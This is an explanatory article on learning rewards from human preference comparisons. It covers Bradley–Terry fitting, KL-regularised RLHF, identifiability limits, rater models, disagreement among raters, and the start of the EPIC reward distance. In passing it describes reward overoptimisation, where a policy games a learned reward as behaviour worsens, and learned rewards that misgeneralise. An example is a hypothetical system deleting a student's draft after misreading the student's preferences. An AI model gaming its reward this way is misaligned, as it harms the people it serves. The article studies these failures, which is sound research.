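# Learning human reward from preference comparisons when the true reward is unknown

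## How a reward is learned from comparisons, and why checking it needs a second reward

Preference-based reward learning is a method of training AI systems on human choices. People choose the better of two samples of a system's behaviour. A program fits a numerical score, called the reward, to many such choices, and the system then trains to maximise that reward.

The method uses reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a reward and adjusts its behaviour to receive more. A designer usually writes the reward in advance, which is easy for an arcade game because the score on the screen will do. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) considers harder tasks, such as a robot cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. The robot needs a reward computed from its sensor readings, and it is not clear how to write one, even though a person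 can recognise a clean table.

Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the idea to two groups who introduced it independently in 2011. Christiano and colleagues scaled it up to deep neural networks. The name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) came later. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used RLHF to turn GPT-3, a language model that continued whatever text it received, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions. ChatGPT then made the technique widely known. RLHF is now one of several stages in a chatbot's training, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, last revised November 2026).

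### The pipeline

Training begins with a policy, which is the system's rule for choosing what to do. In each situation, the policy assigns a probability to every available action. For a game-playing agent, the situation is what the screen shows and the action is a joystick move. For a chatbot, the situation is the user's prompt and the action is a whole answer.

The policy produces behaviour, and people compare samples of it. Christiano and colleagues cut their agents' play into clips of one to two seconds and showed them in pairs to contractors, who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task. A contractor could choose either clip, call them equally good, or say they couldn't be compared, in which case the program discarded the pair. Each choice took three to five seconds on average, and a task needed several hundred to several thousand choices. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors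 ranked four to nine answers to a prompt at a time. Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons because an ordering of nine answers contains 36 pairs.

Next comes the reward model, a neural network that takes in a piece of behaviour and returns a number. No rater ever supplied such a number, so the network has to infer it from the choices, and for that it needs an assumption about how choices arise from rewards. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 for estimating scores from pairwise contests. Write $\hat{R}(\sigma)$ for the learned reward of a clip $\sigma$, summed over its time steps. The probability that a rater prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is then

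$$\hat{P}(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{\hat{R}(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\hat{R}(\sigma^1)} + e^{\hat{R}(\sigma^2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat{R}(\sigma^1) - \hat{R}(\sigma^2))}}$$

If the two clips have equal rewards, the formula gives 50%. If clip 1's reward is higher by 1, it gives 73%, and if it is higher by 3, 95%. Chess ratings work the same way, with the gap in Elo points between two players used to estimate how often the stronger one wins.

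Fitting the model means choosing the network's parameters so that the recorded choices come out as probable as possible. The quantity to minimise is the cross-entropy loss,

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{\text{pairs}} \left[\, m \log p + (1 - m) \log (1 - p) \,\right]$$

where $p$ is the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives to a choice of clip 1, and the sum runs over all recorded pairs. The label $m$ records what the rater did: it is 1 for a choice of clip 1, 0 for a choice of clip 2, and one half for a tie. Take the pair with a reward difference of 1. If the rater picks the favoured clip, the pair adds 0.31 to the loss, and if the rater picks the other, it adds 1.31. Suppose 100 raters see this same pair and 73 of them choose clip 1. A difference of about 1 then makes the loss as small as it can be, and so the fit converts frequencies of choice into distances between rewards.

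The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so adding 100 to every reward changes no prediction. Researchers therefore have to set the zero point themselves. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward model so that answers written by their contractors scored zero on average. Christiano and colleagues adjusted the formula for human error by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, which keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95%. Without this adjustment, the formula predicts that a rater almost never picks the worse clip when the gap in reward is large, but real people make mistakes at a roughly constant rate.

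The last step trains the policy on the learned reward with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Christiano and colleagues ran all the steps at once: the improving agent supplied fresh clips, raters compared them, and the reward model kept updating. With language models, developers usually add a brake. The policy starts as a competent language model $\pi_0$, and training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

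$$\mathbb{E}\left[\hat{r}(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

where $x$ is a prompt and $y$ an answer. The second term is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained policy's outputs have moved from those of the starting policy. Its unit is the nat. At zero nats the two policies behave identically. At one nat, the answers that the trained policy gives are typically about 2.7 times as probable under it as they were at the start. The developer sets $\beta$, and a larger value keeps the policy closer to home.

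The brake is needed because raters compared only certain kinds of answer. Most of the comparisons used for InstructGPT were of outputs from models that had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning, so the further a policy moves from those models, the more its reward is extrapolated. Optimising the learned reward too hard can raise it while the behaviour gets worse, which is called overoptimisation.

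Best-of-n sampling also uses a reward model, but without changing the policy. It draws n answers from the policy and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. A larger n selects more strongly for a high reward-model score, much as longer training does.

### With a known reward and without one

Christiano and colleagues describe two ways to judge their agents, and so to check whether the learned reward is good. The difference between the two is the central difficulty of the subject.

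The quantitative way to evaluate the agent assumes that the rater's choices follow some reward function, so that the rater prefers whichever clip has the higher total reward. Researchers who know that function can measure the agent's total reward under it. Ideally, the agent does nearly as well as one trained on the function directly. Christiano and colleagues could make this comparison for Atari games and simulated robots because those tasks already had a reward function, which they hid from the agent and used to score it.

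The researchers use qualitative evaluation for tasks with no such reward function. They write down a goal in ordinary language, have a person judge how well the agent meets it, and publish videos. They tested a simulated robot's backflips this way. They describe the lack of a reward function as "the situation where our approach would be practically useful", so their quantitative results come from tasks that did not need the method.

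Three different things are called reward. The true reward is the function that would score behaviour exactly as the people concerned want it scored, if such a function exists. The learned reward is the reward model's output. A reference reward is whatever an evaluation uses in place of the true reward, such as a game score. Much of the literature calls the game score the true or ground-truth reward, which is harmless as long as the game is the whole task. A chatbot has no such score, so Ouyang and colleagues mainly measured success by their contractors' preferences on new prompts. They noted that the contractors had not written the prompts and could misjudge what the users wanted.

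Current training practice makes the problem worse, because the tasks left for RLHF are disproportionately those with nothing to check against. Lambert describes a newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which developers use for domains such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. They use preference learning for style and other qualities that are hard to quantify.

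### What a trained policy reveals about its reward

The usual test is to train a policy on the learned reward and look at what it does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, call this the rollout method, where a rollout is one run of the policy from start to finish. The test is appealing because good behaviour is the goal, but it can make a bad reward look good or a good one look bad.

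A false negative occurs when the learned reward matches what the user wants but the training algorithm fails to optimise it, so the policy behaves badly and the evaluator wrongly blames the reward. *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* (Wang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) lists brittle algorithms, poorly chosen settings and chance as common causes. Such failures can be total. In the driving game Enduro, the 2017 agent scored zero, while a later agent with a different training algorithm scored about 1,600 from a broadly similar number of comparisons. Each agent learned its own reward, so this difference only suggests that the training algorithm was at fault, but anyone who had seen only the first result might well have given up on the comparisons.

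False positives are the greater worry, because nothing prompts anyone to look for them. Gleave and colleagues give a small example. An agent can reach three states. The user ranks A above B above C, but the reward model has learned A above C above B. With some numbers attached (theirs has only the rankings), it looks like this:

| State | User's reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 |
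| B | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 |

In every test run, the agent goes to A, where the user wants it. Then the system goes into use somewhere A is out of reach, for example behind a locked door. The agent heads for C, the worst of the three, when it could have gone to B.

Regret puts a figure on the damage. It is the amount of true (or reference) reward that is lost by training on the learned reward instead. With $J_R(\pi)$ for the total reward that policy $\pi$ earns on average under reward $R$,

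$$\text{regret} = J_R(\pi_R) - J_R(\pi_{\hat{R}})$$

where $\pi_R$ is the best policy for the user's reward and $\pi_{\hat{R}}$ the best policy for the learned one. While A is available, both policies earn 2 and the regret is zero. Once A is gone, the first earns 1 and the second earns 0, so the regret is 1, which is everything that was still at stake. The learned reward did not change in between. It had one of the three pairwise rankings wrong from the start, and the wrong one concerned two states that the agent had no reason to visit.

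The rollout method measures regret only in the environment where the test takes place. A tester could find this fault by deliberately locking the door, but would have to think of doing so, and a realistic environment has many other features that might need to be varied. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) gives a related reason for avoiding the method, because a trained policy shows only the behaviour that the learned reward ranks highest, while a direct comparison of two reward functions also covers how they rank everything else. The other reason is that every candidate reward needs its own training run. However, the paper's alternative is to compare the learned reward with a ground-truth reward, so it can be used only when a ground-truth reward is available.

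*CriticHack* (2026) examines reward models that score robots from video. One of them detected which task the robot was performing but not which object the instruction named. A robot trained on such a reward can learn to perform the right task on the wrong object. Neither the reward model's overall accuracy nor the policy's success rate reveals this problem. The success rate records a failure if the robot fumbles and also if it skillfully handles the wrong object, though only the second points to a problem with the reward. *CriticHack* proposes monitoring training with measurements of the outcome that do not depend on the reward.

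### Four causes of bad behaviour

When a policy behaves badly, the developer needs to know why, because different causes need different fixes. For example, more comparisons will not help an agent whose training algorithm is unstable. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) name four possible causes in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. The reward model may fail to fit the comparisons. The agent may fail to maximise the learned reward. Raters may mislabel pairs, choosing the clip they would call worse on reflection. Or raters may label accurately, but according to a reward that differs from the one used in the evaluation, which in this paper is the Atari score.

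To tell these causes of failure apart, the researchers mainly used a simulated rater, a program that answers each comparison by looking up which clip earned more points. Because its answers always match the game score, using it in place of a human rules out both mislabelling and differing aims. If the agent still plays badly, the fault must lie in the reward model's fit or the policy's training. This test works only because the researchers already have the reward that the method is supposed to discover.

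A reward model's loss is hard to judge without knowing the lowest loss achievable. With a simulated rater that never errs, only ties keep the loss above zero, and each tie contributes at least 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) however good the model is. Ibarz and colleagues could therefore calculate the minimum loss and compare their model's loss with it. With people, inconsistent choices raise the minimum by an unknown amount. Even when the minimum is known, a loss well above it doesn't always mean that the model is poor. In Enduro, the loss stayed at more than four times the minimum, but the agent still drove well because the model had mostly missed trivial differences between near-identical clips. Ibarz and colleagues could tell that these errors were harmless because they also plotted the learned reward against the game score, over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps. A perfect model would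 put every point on a straight line, but the plot can't be made without a game score.

Weak policy training is hard to spot for a similar reason. A developer can watch the learned reward rise and level off, but can't tell from that level how much more a better algorithm would have earned. The usual comparison is with an agent trained directly on the reference reward. Ibarz and colleagues made this comparison and noted that it favors the agent trained on the reference reward, which sees the reward at every step, while their own agent received feedback on less than 1% of its experience.

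The two remaining causes involve people, and they are hard to separate without a reference. A rater who picks the unexpected clip may have made a mistake or may prefer that clip. Ibarz and colleagues report that their human raters made mistakes 5% to 10% of the time, and they estimated the effect by having the simulated rater give wrong answers at set rates. But calling a choice a mistake requires knowing the right answer. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and we can't tell from that figure how much of the disagreement came from carelessness and how much from differences in taste.

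Sometimes the difference in aims is obvious. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, a human rater marked down clips in which the character died. The game score does not penalise death, and the agent became passive and scored poorly. Judged by the score, which was the reference reward, the human's labels were at fault. Someone who wanted a cautious agent might blame the score instead, and measuring the agent's score could not settle the disagreement. InstructGPT's developers knowingly used different priorities for training and evaluation. When helpfulness conflicted with truthfulness or harmlessness, contractors put helpfulness first when labelling the training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

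Overoptimisation is another failure that researchers can't detect without a reference reward model, because the score from the reward model in use rises steadily. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) explains the graph that researchers use to show it. The graph plots the scores from the reward model in use and a separate reference reward model against the KL divergence from the starting policy. The widening gap between the two curves measures the overoptimisation.

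Gleave and colleagues concede that comparison with a ground-truth reward "is rarely possible outside of benchmarks". Researchers have responded partly by working out mathematically what comparisons can and cannot determine in principle, and partly by running experiments in which a game score or a large reward model stands in for the true reward. Others test the reward model without a stand-in, by using human comparisons it has not seen or tasks with checkable answers, or by looking for signs of trouble that can be detected without any reference. People can also judge the trained system directly, before and after its release.

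## What mathematics says comparisons can and cannot determine

Even if raters compared every possible pair of clips as many times as anyone wanted, and the reward model matched their choices exactly, a different reward might match them equally well. More comparisons could not distinguish the two. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call such a reward partially identifiable. They point out that this ambiguity does harm only if it changes the outcome. If two rewards fit the data and lead to the same best policy, someone who only wants the policy can use either.

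### Scale, constants and shaping

A more general version of the Bradley–Terry formula multiplies the difference in reward by a number $k$, which represents the rater's consistency. A rater with a large $k$ almost always picks the clip with the higher reward, and a rater with $k$ near zero picks almost at random. Only the product of $k$ and the reward difference affects the prediction. A difference of 2 at $k = 0.5$ gives a 73% chance of picking the higher-reward clip, and so does a difference of 1 at $k = 1$. The data therefore can't show whether a rater has strong preferences but chooses inconsistently, or has weaker preferences and chooses more consistently. Researchers usually set $k$ to 1, so that the scale of the learned reward also reflects the rater's consistency, as *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) does.

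Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, so not knowing the reward's scale is often harmless. The scale matters when training weighs the reward against something else, such as a KL penalty. Doubling the reward then has the same effect as halving the penalty's weight. A reward model fitted to comparisons from careless raters will have smaller rewards, so the same penalty will keep the policy closer to its starting point.

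A constant added to the reward at every step can cause a bigger problem. Suppose reaching a goal is worth 1, and an agent can get there in 2 steps or 10. One reward function subtracts 0.1 for each step, and another adds 0.1.

| Route | Total at −0.1 a step | Total at +0.1 a step |
|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 10 steps | 0 | 2.0 |

Comparisons between clips of equal length cannot distinguish a constant penalty for each step from a constant bonus, because switching from one to the other adds the same amount to both clips' total reward. But the two lead to different behavior. With a penalty, the agent takes the short route to its goal, while a bonus leads it to delay arriving, indefinitely if there is no time limit.

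Knox and colleagues ran into this problem in experiments on grid worlds where an episode ends at the goal. The standard method did extremely badly until they added a fix. They suspect that the problem is part of why researchers, including Christiano and colleagues, so often make every episode the same length.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, describe a remedy: let clips continue past the end of the episode, with a reward of zero for every step after it. Take two clips of three steps. In one, the agent reaches the goal on the first step, which ends the episode. In the other, it wanders for all three steps. The totals differ by 1.2 if a step costs 0.1 and by 0.8 if a step earns 0.1, so raters should choose the successful clip 77% of the time in the first case and 69% in the second. The constant now affects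 which clips raters choose, provided that they treat the empty steps as worth nothing.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if $k$ is known and raters follow the Bradley–Terry formula, unlimited comparisons determine the reward of every step that can occur. This seems to contradict the above, but their raters compare clips of any length, even a single step against no steps at all, and a constant added to every step's reward doesn't cancel when the clips differ in length. What the data can determine therefore depends on which pairs the raters see.

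If raters see only whole episodes, played from the start, another ambiguity appears. Potential shaping changes a reward by giving every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$ and paying the agent for moving to states with higher numbers:

$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $a$ is the action, $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which sets how much less a later reward counts. If $\gamma = 1$ and a bridge has the number 5 while everywhere else has 0, the agent gains 5 on stepping onto the bridge and loses 5 on stepping off, so crossing it leaves the episode's total unchanged. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that shaping never changes which policy is best, so it is harmless for training an agent. But it can mislead anyone who inspects the learned reward step by step, because a large bonus for stepping onto a bridge may have nothing to do with what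 the raters wanted.

Comparisons don't constrain the reward for events that can't happen in the environment where the clips were recorded. If the training building has no stairs, the reward for throwing a box down the stairs is whatever the network extrapolates. Skalse and colleagues note that nothing can be guaranteed once the agent moves to an environment where the reachable states are very different.

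### What raters' errors reveal

A rater who sometimes makes mistakes can be more informative than one who never does. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the rate of mistakes depends on how far apart two rewards are, so the size of the gap can be inferred from how often the rater errs. If the rater never errs, the choices reveal only which reward is higher.

In an example from Knox and colleagues' 2022 paper, an agent can stay safe for a reward of 0 or take a gamble with even odds of winning a prize or losing 10. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average if the prize is 11, so the agent should take it, but −0.5 if the prize is 9, so the agent should refuse. A rater who never errs prefers winning to safety and safety to losing in both cases, so even infinitely many of these comparisons won't determine what the agent should do.

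If all the rewards are divided by ten and the rater errs as Bradley–Terry predicts with $k = 1$, the rater picks the winning clip over the safe one 75% of the time when the prize is 1.1, and 71% of the time when it is 0.9. Making the right decision about the gamble requires detecting that difference of four percentage points, which would take several hundred answers to this one pair. It also depends on the rater's errors following the Bradley–Terry formula. A rater who slips on one pair in ten, however large the difference in reward, would pick the winning clip 90% of the time at either prize, and the fitted difference would be 2.2 both times. Skalse and colleagues warn that their positive result relies heavily on the exact form of the noise.

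*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* includes a way to measure the uncertainty that remains after error-free answers. For a new pair of behaviours, the method finds the smallest and largest difference in reward under any reward function consistent with the answers so far. If some of these functions rank one behaviour higher and some the other, the pair is worth showing to a rater. If they all rank the same one higher, the method counts the uncertainty as zero, even when the difference could be anything from 1 to 10,000. That is reasonable for learning an order, but a decision about a gamble depends on the size of the difference.

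Other researchers have tried to do without the formula. *Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2026) assumes only that a larger advantage in reward makes a choice more likely, and that the rule relating reward to choice treats both options alike. The algorithm makes a small random change to the policy, runs the old and new versions, and asks a rater to choose between a batch of episodes from each. After many such votes, it moves the policy in the direction of the change if the new version won the majority, and in the opposite direction if it lost. Zhang and Ying prove that the policy approaches a point where small changes no longer help, up to an error that depends partly on the size of the batches.

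The gamble shows why batches are necessary. Suppose the rater sees one episode from a policy that gambles and one from a policy that plays safe, and nearly always picks the better outcome. The gambling policy wins about half the votes whether the prize is 11 or 9. With larger batches, the rater can compare averages, but a batch needs about 440 gambles for its average to have the correct sign five times in six. Zhang and Ying concede that people may not be able to judge large batches accurately, and they tested the algorithm with simulated preferences. Their method also doesn't train a reward model, so there is none to examine afterwards.

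### Whether raters add up reward or judge decisions

The standard model assumes that raters respond to the total reward inside a clip. Knox and colleagues doubt that people do this. Suppose an agent moves on a grid where each step gives a reward of −1 until it reaches a goal. In one two-step clip the agent walks towards the goal, and in another it walks away. Both clips total −2, so the model predicts that raters are equally likely to choose either one, but most people would prefer the first.

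The 2022 paper proposes that raters respond to regret instead. In this use, regret belongs to a clip, and it measures how much reward the agent threw away through its decisions during the clip. If $V^*(s)$ is the most reward that an agent can still earn from state $s$, and chance plays no part, then

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \left[R(\sigma) + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\right]$$

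Suppose both clips begin five steps from the goal, where the best possible total is −5. The agent that walks towards the goal ends three steps from it, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The agent that walks away ends seven steps from it, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. If the Bradley–Terry formula uses regret instead of total reward, it predicts a strong preference for the clip of the agent walking towards the goal.

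Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited regret-based preferences determine which policies are best in the environment the clips come from, even if raters never make errors. Optimal clips have zero regret and all others have more, so the top-ranked clips reveal every optimal action. Preferences based on total reward don't guarantee this when raters never make errors or when episodes vary in length. They also can't determine the discount factor when each clip is a single step, as in chatbot training, where a whole answer counts as one step.

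To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues built a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. A van earns 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. Road surfaces, coins and roadblocks change the total by smaller amounts. The researchers recruited people online, taught them the game with the rewards stated in dollars, and asked each to compare 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After dropping those who scored poorly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

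On comparisons not used for fitting, the average loss was 0.62 for the total-reward model, 0.57 for the regret model and 0.69 for a coin toss. These losses correspond to giving a typical recorded choice a probability of about 54%, 57% and 50%. The regret model describes the choices better, but neither model predicts individual choices well. More direct evidence for the regret model comes from pairs with the same difference in total reward, where people still tended to favour the clip that left the van in a better position.

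The regret model also led to better policies, mainly when data were scarce. With roughly 18 to 90 human comparisons, it produced a near-optimal policy more often than the total-reward model, and with 180 or more both models always did. Knox and colleagues had collected some of the pairs specifically to help the total-reward model, which did worse than moving at random without them. They also generated artificial preferences in 100 random versions of the game, and each model learned from preferences that followed its own assumptions. The regret model reached near-optimal play more often at every dataset size. This second experiment shows that regret-based preferences would be more useful if people could supply them, but it did not test whether people do.

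The participants knew the reward because the researchers had taught it to them, and only for that reason did it make sense to exclude people who liked hitting sheep. Raters comparing chatbot answers have not been taught a reward. The regret model also assumes that raters can recognise a good decision, which Knox and colleagues expect to be less true where raters have less expertise.

If people do judge decisions, most existing reward models were fitted under the wrong assumption. The 2023 paper shows that such a model learns an approximation of the optimal advantage function, which scores an action by how much worse it is than the best one available. The best action in each state scores 0 and worse actions score below 0. An exact advantage function used as the reward still leads to the right policy, and does so faster than the true reward, because each score already includes the action's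 long-term consequences. Knox and colleagues think this may be why the standard method works so well even though it models people's preferences poorly.

A learned advantage function is never exact, and the constant per step matters again when the function is used as a reward. The agent will circle forever if some loop has a positive total, and will try to end the episode if every loop has a negative total. In 75 of 1,080 training runs, using the learned function as a reward gave a different result from picking the highest-scoring action. The sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which approach would do better in 73 of those 75. Letting clips run past the end of the episode reduces the bias but does not remove it.

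Using an advantage function as the reward also goes wrong when the environment changes. Suppose the quickest way to a goal is through a door, so opening the door scores 0. Someone then locks the door, leaving a longer route. Pushing on the locked door still scores 0, while walking away scores below 0, so the agent pushes forever. Under the real reward of −1 a step, it would have taken the longer route. Skalse and colleagues prove a general result for rewards that depend on where a step leads. Any data that can be computed from the long-term values of actions, such as regret, leave the reward essentially unconstrained wherever actions have new effects. Knox and colleagues' guarantee about the best policies therefore holds only in the original environment.

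The 2023 paper applies the same reading to chatbots. Developers train a chatbot to maximise the score of its next answer without considering later turns. This is hard to justify if the score is a reward, because an agent should maximise its total reward over the whole conversation. It makes sense if the score is an advantage, because an agent that picks the highest advantage at every turn is acting optimally. The code is the same either way, so we can't tell from successful training which interpretation is right.

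### Separating goals from irrationality

Total reward and regret are two of many rules by which a person might turn goals into choices. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers the case where nobody knows the rule. It describes a person as a reward plus a planner, the procedure that turns the reward into behaviour, biases included. An observer sees only the behaviour. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward, because the planner could ignore the reward and produce that behaviour regardless.

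The same choices could come from a rational agent pursuing a goal, an agent who wants nothing and acts out of habit, or an agent who wants the opposite and gets every decision wrong. In the Bradley–Terry formula, the last possibility means flipping the signs of both $k$ and the reward it multiplies, which leaves their product and every predicted choice unchanged. Researchers rule this out by assuming that $k$ is positive, meaning that people tend to choose what they want. That assumption is reasonable, but it doesn't come from the data.

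*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, a 2019 paper by Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, gives a less artificial example. A student starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. People naturally conclude that the student misjudged the time. A system that assumes people overvalue short-term pleasure might infer that the student enjoys writing at night, and delete the draft so the student can enjoy writing it again.

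Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here. Negating both the reward and the planner takes only a few extra characters in a program, so an explanation and its opposite are about equally simple. They also argue that a sensible account of human behaviour is more complicated than a degenerate one, because it has to specify the exact size of each bias. This second argument is weaker because they have no proof. Human psychology may be complicated, but there may be no simpler way to produce the same behaviour. Even if the sensible account were the simplest, an observer would still need some assumption to determine the reward's sign.

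Armstrong and Mindermann say their result is "no reason for despair". People often agree when they judge one another's goals and mistakes, so they must share assumptions that go beyond the behaviour they observe. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. The practical question is how few of them are needed to infer a person's goals.

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from demonstrations of a task, using simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and that either the person is close to optimal or the goals are known for some of the tasks. Learning the bias helped compared with assuming the wrong one, but the neural network used to model the planner was inaccurate enough to outweigh the gain.

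Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask instead how much harm a slightly wrong model of people can do. Their work also concerns demonstrations. In the worst case the harm is unlimited, since they can construct a person who differs only slightly from the model but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. That person has to deviate at precisely the actions that appear in the data. For better-behaved people, Hong and colleagues prove that

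$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde{\theta} - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde{\pi})\right]$$

where $\theta^*$ and $\tilde{\theta}$ are the parameters of the true and inferred rewards, $\pi^*$ is how the person really acts, and $\tilde{\pi}$ is how the model assumes the person acts. Halving the error in the model of the person halves the bound on the error in the reward. The condition is roughly that someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better. In experiments with grid worlds and a lunar-landing game, small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the reward, for simulated biases and for one that the researchers had derived from human play.

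This is encouraging for people working on better models of raters, but it doesn't let them check a particular reward model. The constant $c$ measures how quickly the predicted behaviour changes as the reward changes. If two rewards lead to the same predicted behaviour, as when they differ by the same amount at every step, $c$ is zero and the bound gives no information. Hong and colleagues assume this doesn't happen. The right-hand side also compares the person with the rater model at the true reward, so nobody can calculate it when the true reward is unknown.

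A known bias can even make a person's reward easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which two rewards lie near a hole. A rational person avoids the hole whichever reward they value more, and so reveals nothing about the rewards. An overoptimistic person risks the hole to reach the reward they value more, so an observer who knows about the optimism can tell which one it is.

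### When raters disagree

A training dataset usually pools the choices of many people. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) introduces the term "hidden context" for information that affects raters' judgements but that the reward model doesn't receive, such as the rater's identity.

Suppose that 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B by 1 unit, and the other 40% prefer B by 5 units. If everyone always picks their own favourite, A wins 60% of the comparisons. The Bradley–Terry fit then gives A a reward 0.4 higher than B's. But the average advantage of A over B is

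$$0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 5 = -1.4$$

so B is better on average. The reward model has learned the result of a vote, and a vote ignores how much each person cares. More data from the same raters would only make the model more certain that A is better.

The result also depends on how consistent the raters are. If each of them erred as Bradley–Terry predicts with $k = 1$, the 60% with a mild preference for A would often choose B by mistake, while the other 40% would almost never choose A. A would then win only 44% of the comparisons, and the model would rank B first even though nobody's preferences had changed.

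Fitting a separate reward model for each person would show who prefers what, but it wouldn't recover the −1.4, because that figure requires a common unit across people and comparisons can't separate strength of preference from consistency. Someone who picks B every time may care about it five times as much as the others do, or may just be more careful. Developers who want to weigh one person's strong preference against another's weak one need other evidence of strength, or a rule such as giving everyone equal weight.

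*Distributional Preference Learning* estimates a range of possible utilities for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range is a sign that hidden context may be affecting the comparisons, and developers can then train the model to avoid answers that some people might strongly dislike. The paper leaves open under what conditions the estimated range is accurate. When anonymous raters compare only one pair of answers, their choices can't show whether they disagree or are merely unsure. A 60–40 split in favour of A could come from two groups with firm opposing views, or from one group whose members all lean slightly towards A. Asking the same people again would help, because those with firm views would repeat their answers, while those who only lean towards A would give the same answer twice just 52% of the time.

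### Whether there is a true reward at all

Everything above assumes that a true reward exists but is hard to find. Zhang and Ying describe this as the usual belief in reinforcement learning, that every problem has a true reward and the best policy maximises it. A good argument for this belief comes from von Neumann and Morgenstern, who proved in the 1940s that if a person's choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions, some numerical utility accounts for all of them. Only the utility's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Skalse and colleagues apply this to rewards and find that consistent choices between gambles over whole episodes determine the reward of everything reachable, up to scale and potential shaping, neither of which affects which policy is best. On this view, inconsistent answers are mistakes, and the true reward is what remains after correcting them.

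The first objection is that people don't always meet the conditions. Shah and colleagues note that most people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but some of them take the $100 when the thirtieth day arrives. Armstrong and Mindermann cite experiments in which people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. People's statements about their own values can also vary with the order of the questions. Correcting mistakes requires deciding which of a person's answers are mistaken, and that again takes a normative assumption.

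A group's preferences can be inconsistent even when each member's are consistent. Suppose one rater ranks three answers A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three raters then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No reward can put A above B, B above C, and C above A. The Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same reward and predicts an even split on every pair, although the real split is two to one. So comparisons can sometimes show that no single reward accounts for a group's choices, even though they can never show that a particular reward is the true one.

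The answer affects what counts as an error when evaluating a reward model. If each person has a true reward but a group doesn't, the group's reference reward depends on how the evaluator chooses to combine its members' rewards. For the raters who split 60–40 over A and B, a reward model that ranks B first is wrong if the reference is the majority choice, but right if the reference is average utility.

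## Measuring how far a learned reward is from a reference reward

An evaluator who has a reference reward, such as a game score, could average the gaps between the two rewards on the same steps. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that this average can overstate or understate how much the rewards differ. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 makes the gaps very large but leaves the best policy unchanged. Potential shaping, such as the bonus for stepping onto a bridge, also creates gaps without changing the best policy. But if one reward is the other with its sign flipped, and neither ever exceeds 0.001 in size, the gaps are at most 0.002 even though the best policy for one is the worst for the other.

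Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), that is unaffected by such changes and can be computed without training a policy.

### Building the EPIC distance

EPIC begins by rewriting each reward function in a standard form, so that all shaped versions of the same reward come out identical. This is called canonicalisation:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\, m(s') - m(s) - \gamma\, \bar{m}$$

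Here $m(s)$ is the average reward for going from $s$ to a random state by a random action, and $\bar{m}$ is the average of $m$ over random states. The formula takes the reward for going from $s$ to $s'$, adds $\gamma$ times the average reward for leaving $s'$, and subtracts both the average reward for leaving $s$ and $\gamma$ times the average reward for a transition between two random states.

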